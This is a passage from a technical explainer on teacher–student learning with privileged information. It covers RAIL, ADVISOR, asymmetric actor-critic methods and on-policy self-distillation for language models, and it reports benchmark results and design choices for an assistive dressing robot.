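A designer can also train the teacher to use only information that the student will have. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, presented a method for this at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The designer doesn't have to list the permitted variables by hand. Two networks, called *encoders*, turn the teacher's and the student's observations into lists of numbers, and training alternates between two stages:

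1. **Align the encoders.** The program collects pairs of observations that show the same moment from the teacher's and the student's side. It trains the encoders to give matching outputs within each pair and different outputs for different moments. Information that only the teacher has cannot help produce a match, so it tends to drop out. A further term discourages encoder changes that would alter the current policy's actions.
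2. **Train the policy.** The teacher learns from reward, using only its encoder's output. Reward does not change the encoders during this stage.

After training, the student runs the same policy with its own encoder. Mammadov and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. In Corners, the agent must reach a goal in one corner of a grid. In TunnelVision, it must cross a grid of obstacles, and in CollectHealth it must gather boxes in a room. In QuarterCheetah, it must make a two-legged robot run while seeing only half the scene in its images. The table gives the student's success rate for the first three tasks and its total reward for the last, averaged over five training runs.

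| Task | What only the teacher sees | Cloning | DAgger | SITT | RAIL | Reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | Which corner holds the goal | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TunnelVision | Obstacles beside and behind it | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CollectHealth | Where all the boxes are | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| QuarterCheetah | Exact joint positions and speeds | −268 | −484 | 721 | 2,510 | 1,824 |

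SITT is an earlier method that penalizes the teacher for actions the student cannot copy. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the missing information, those trained with cloning, DAgger and SITT all matched or came close to their teachers. The earlier failures therefore came mainly from the students having less information than their teachers.

The researchers also checked whether the teacher's encoder had dropped the private information. In Corners, a small network trained to predict the goal's corner from the encoder's output was right 25.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A similar network recovered the agent's position every time. When they let reward change the encoders as well, the student's success rate in Corners fell to 28%.

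Restricting what a teacher sees can make it slower without lowering its success rate. In Corners, a teacher that sees the goal can reach it in 4 moves, while one that doesn't has to tour the corners, which takes 4, 12, 20 or 28 moves, or 16 on average. Both finish within the 60-move limit, so both can score 1.00.

RAIL's advantage in QuarterCheetah may come partly from training settings. Its restricted teacher scored 2,628 and the unrestricted one 2,187, even though seeing less information cannot raise a teacher's best attainable score. Mammadov and colleagues found training unstable for the unrestricted teacher and the reward-only learner, so they gave both a learning rate one-fifteenth of RAIL's. All the tests were in simulation, and there is no formal guarantee that the student can reproduce the teacher.

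### Giving the student memory or reward

Memory narrows the gap when past observations reveal the context. It can be combined with RAIL, whose student in CollectHealth receives the last five camera images. If a dressing robot's observation included its earlier starts and any sleeve catches, the shared encoding could retain them and the restricted teacher could learn to change sides after a catch. But memory alone does not make a student gather information that its teacher never needed.

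A student that learns from reward can learn that looking is useful. In RAIL's tests, learning from reward alone matched RAIL on the two grid tasks and did better than cloning on all four tasks. COSIL, which adds a bonus for agreeing with a privileged teacher, did worse than learning from reward alone, scoring 0.28, 0.00 and 0.08 on the first three tasks and −308 on the last.

Weihs and colleagues try to use the teacher only where the student can copy it. Their method, ADVISOR, trains an extra network only to imitate the teacher from the student's observations. Where this network closely reproduces the teacher's choice, the student mostly imitates, and elsewhere it mostly learns from reward. Before the dressing robot presses on the arms, the extra network would give each side a probability of 50%, while the teacher would put all its probability on one side. The robot would therefore learn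 from reward and could discover that pressing helps. Once it had pressed, its observations would show which arm was weak, and it could copy the teacher. On a suite of 13 tasks, ADVISOR did better than imitation, reward alone and simpler combinations of the two.

Another option is to give the extra information to the part of the program that evaluates actions during training. In *asymmetric actor-critic* methods, a value estimate may use the full state while the policy uses only the student's observations. The policy learns from reward, so it doesn't copy a better-informed teacher's choices. Cai and colleagues warn that a value estimate based on the state alone can bias the policy, so the estimate should also use the student's history or beliefs.

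### On-policy self-distillation

Since early 2026, many researchers have applied the same idea to language models. In *on-policy self-distillation*, a model that has seen the solution to a problem teaches a copy of itself that has not. Robert and Qader (2026), in the review *One Symptom, Three Levers*, describe the basic procedure:

1. The student reads a problem and writes an attempt.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, reads the problem, the reference solution and the attempt. At each point in the attempt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word).
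3. Training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

For a problem $x$, solution $r$ and attempt $y$, the loss before averaging is

$$\sum_t D_{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, r, y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $q$ is the teacher, $p$ is the student and $y_{<t}$ is the attempt so far. The method needs no larger model and gives feedback on every token, whereas a reward for the final answer gives one number per attempt. As in DAgger, the teacher responds to the student's own attempts, so the student does not learn to treat its own actions as the expert's.

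A solution also differs from a patient's weak arm because a capable enough student could work the solution out from the problem, so the gap should narrow as students improve.

### What the teacher gains from the solution

Seeing the solution makes the teacher better at the task. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) cut students' attempts short at various points and let the model continue with or without the solution. They used Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. When the original attempt had ended in a wrong answer, the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters (1.7B), reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. For the 4B model, the figures were 67% and 50%. When the original attempt had succeeded, the figures for the smallest model were 99% and 95%.

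The teacher's advantage is therefore concentrated in failed attempts, where the student is least able to reproduce its reasoning. Hossain and colleagues prove that part of the loss cannot be removed there. Let $\bar q$ be the teacher's average over all the solutions $R$ that are possible given what the student sees, $z$. The expected loss at one token splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[D_{KL}(q_R\,\|\,p)\big] = I(A;R \mid z) + D_{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p).$$

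The first part, which the student cannot change, is the *mutual information* between the teacher's next token $A$ and the solution. It measures how much the token reveals about the solution beyond what the student already knows. The student can reduce the second part to zero by matching the average.

Suppose two methods are equally likely to appear in the solution, and the teacher assigns 90% probability to the first word of the right one. The best student assigns 50% to each word, so its predictions are less confident than the teacher's and a loss of 0.37 remains. The proof covers the plain loss. Common versions of the method cap each token's contribution to the loss, which changes what the student learns.

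### Gains and losses in students

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. After training with full solutions, all five had lower average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

| Model | Before | After | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | 17% |
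| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | 5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | 1% |

The 17% loss that Robert and Qader quote is therefore the worst of the five. A comparison with a larger teacher gives clearer evidence about the cause. When an 8B teacher without the solution taught the 1.7B student, the student's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the same teacher also saw the solution, the student's accuracy fell to 35.0%.

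Kaur and colleagues link the damage to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often mark a change of approach. A teacher given the solution has less need to change approach, so it discourages these words and the student writes fewer of them. The trained models did at least as well as before when they had to answer briefly, but worse when they had room for long reasoning. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm than showing the full solution. But Robert and Qader rank the final answer as the riskiest thing to show, partly because it did harm in a study where a stronger model taught a weaker one.

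Showing the teacher full solutions can also hurt students when the model does not write long reasoning. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used one such model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. With full solutions, the teacher solved 95.9% of 725 problems within eight tries, up from 76.4%. But the student's score on a separate competition fell from 66% to 56%, a drop of only about three of its 30 problems. The student also began to refer to "the given solution" when it had only the question.

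Hossain and colleagues, however, reported gains of 3.1 points for the 1.7B model, 2.0 for the 4B model and 0.1 for the 8B model on the same three competitions that Kaur and colleagues used. The difference may depend partly on when researchers measure performance. Hossain and colleagues tested the models every 20 steps and selected a checkpoint. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, trained for the same 100 steps but evaluated the final models, which scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below their starting level when both teacher and student used long reasoning. How much the gain shrinks in larger models also depends on the training budget. With up to four times as many problems, Hossain and colleagues' 8B model gained 2.2 points.

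### Testing whether the solution helps

Qiu and Agarwal examined the steps between a well-informed teacher and a better student. The table gives success rates without and with the solution.

| Test | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher solves problems the model had always failed | 2.9% → 40.5% | 1.1% → 64.2% | 0% → 58.6% |
| Teacher recovers from a student's error | 48.5% → 74.5% | 66.0% → 88.5% | 63.0% → 88.5% |
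| Chosen continuation leads to a right answer | 57.4% → 63.1% | 73.7% → 74.3% | 80.5% → 79.3% |

For the last test, the student wrote four short continuations from a point just before an error. Qiu and Agarwal selected one using the student's own probabilities, and another using how much more probable it was under the informed teacher than under the student. The second method's choice was reliably better only for the smallest model. This result is about the quality of the teacher's feedback, and does not show that only small students benefit from training.

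They also trained students with teachers that saw only the problem. The largest lasting gains came when the teacher used long reasoning and the student did not. In that setting, students of the problem-only teacher finished ahead of those of the informed teacher by 15.2 points at 4B and 8.6 points at 8B, with no clear difference at 1.7B. Much of the improvement therefore came from the teacher's longer reasoning rather than from the solution.

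Showing the teacher the solution can still help if the designer filters the feedback. When teacher and student both used long reasoning, a variant called Purified OPSD, which discounts preferences that come from the solution alone, finished 0.7 to 1.9 points above the starting level. A teacher that saw only the problem could not have produced this gain, because it would have been identical to the student and had nothing to teach it.

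Other remedies limit what the teacher sees or which attempts it responds to:

- **Show part of the solution.** Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, starts from a teacher that sees the first half and adds a fraction $\lambda$ of the change in log-probability caused by the rest. If there are two possible next tokens and the half-informed teacher gives one of them 50% while the fully informed teacher gives it 99%, $\lambda = 0.6$ produces a target of 94%. This method scored 2.3 points higher than teaching with the full solution and reduced unsupported shortcuts by 21.7%. Full-solution teaching had itself gained 9.8 points over the starting model, so it is not always harmful.
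- **Show the next step.** Du and colleagues break each solution into linked steps and show the teacher those the student has reached, plus the ones that follow directly. Together with a rule that gives less weight to feedback the student finds very surprising, this raised the share of problems solved within eight tries to 72.5%, which was 6.7 points more than the standard method.
- **Teach on successful attempts.** Hossain and colleagues keep only attempts with a correct final answer and usually show the teacher one of the student's other attempts in place of the solution. The gains were 3.6, 3.8 and 3.2 points for the three model sizes. The price is more writing by the model, since the method generates eight attempts per problem.

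### Choices before collecting data

An engineer who has not yet collected any data can avoid much of this trouble. The table uses the earlier example of the robot that can press on each arm at a penalty of 0.1.

| Choice | Value the student can reach |
|---|---|
| Teacher sees the arm and the student copies it | 0.5 |
| Record the arm and let the robot see it at work | 1 |
| Hide the arm from the teacher and train it on reward | 0.9 |
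| Give the student a sensor that is right 95% of the time | 0.95 |
| Let the student learn from reward as well | 0.9 |

**Recording the context** is the simplest choice if the robot will see the arm once deployed, because ordinary cloning is then enough. If privacy rules forbid keeping the context for every patient, a small labeled sample may still identify the expert's rule. If the robot will not see the arm, labels cannot guide its actions, but the engineer can use them to see how strongly the expert's choices depended on the missing information.

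**Hiding the context from the teacher** suits experts trained in simulation. Nobody should stop a human carer from seeing a patient's weak arm just to make the records easier to copy. To use RAIL, the engineer has to save both the teacher's and the student's observations of the same moments, which is easy to arrange in advance but may be impossible afterward.

The engineer can **make the missing context inferable** by adding a sensor, keeping a longer history, or asking carers to press on each arm as a routine and log the result. With the 95% sensor, the robot should always choose the more likely side, because copying the teacher's proportions would lower its value to 0.905. A privileged teacher can also demonstrate how to gather the missing information. In *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher*, Meng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a teacher for ordering medical tests.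 It sees the diagnosis and the results of tests not yet ordered, but it can only recommend the test that would most improve the prediction. On records of brain tumor patients, the student achieved 90% of the possible gain in accuracy at less than a quarter of the cost of all the tests.

**Adding reward** to the data, by logging whether each episode went well, lets the engineer evaluate a policy by its results instead of its resemblance to the expert. If the student can also practice with reward, it may discover actions that the expert never needed. If the robot can see the context when deployed, reward also makes corrective trajectory sampling possible. Learning from reward in these ways requires practice, which should take place in a simulator if mistakes could hurt someone.

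A small trial can help the engineer decide what the teacher may see. The engineer trains one network to predict the teacher's actions from the student's observations and another to predict them from the teacher's own. If the first network stays much less accurate as the data grow, the teacher is probably using information that the student lacks. For a language model, the engineer should also train a student whose teacher sees only the problem, and show the teacher solutions only if doing so produces a better student.
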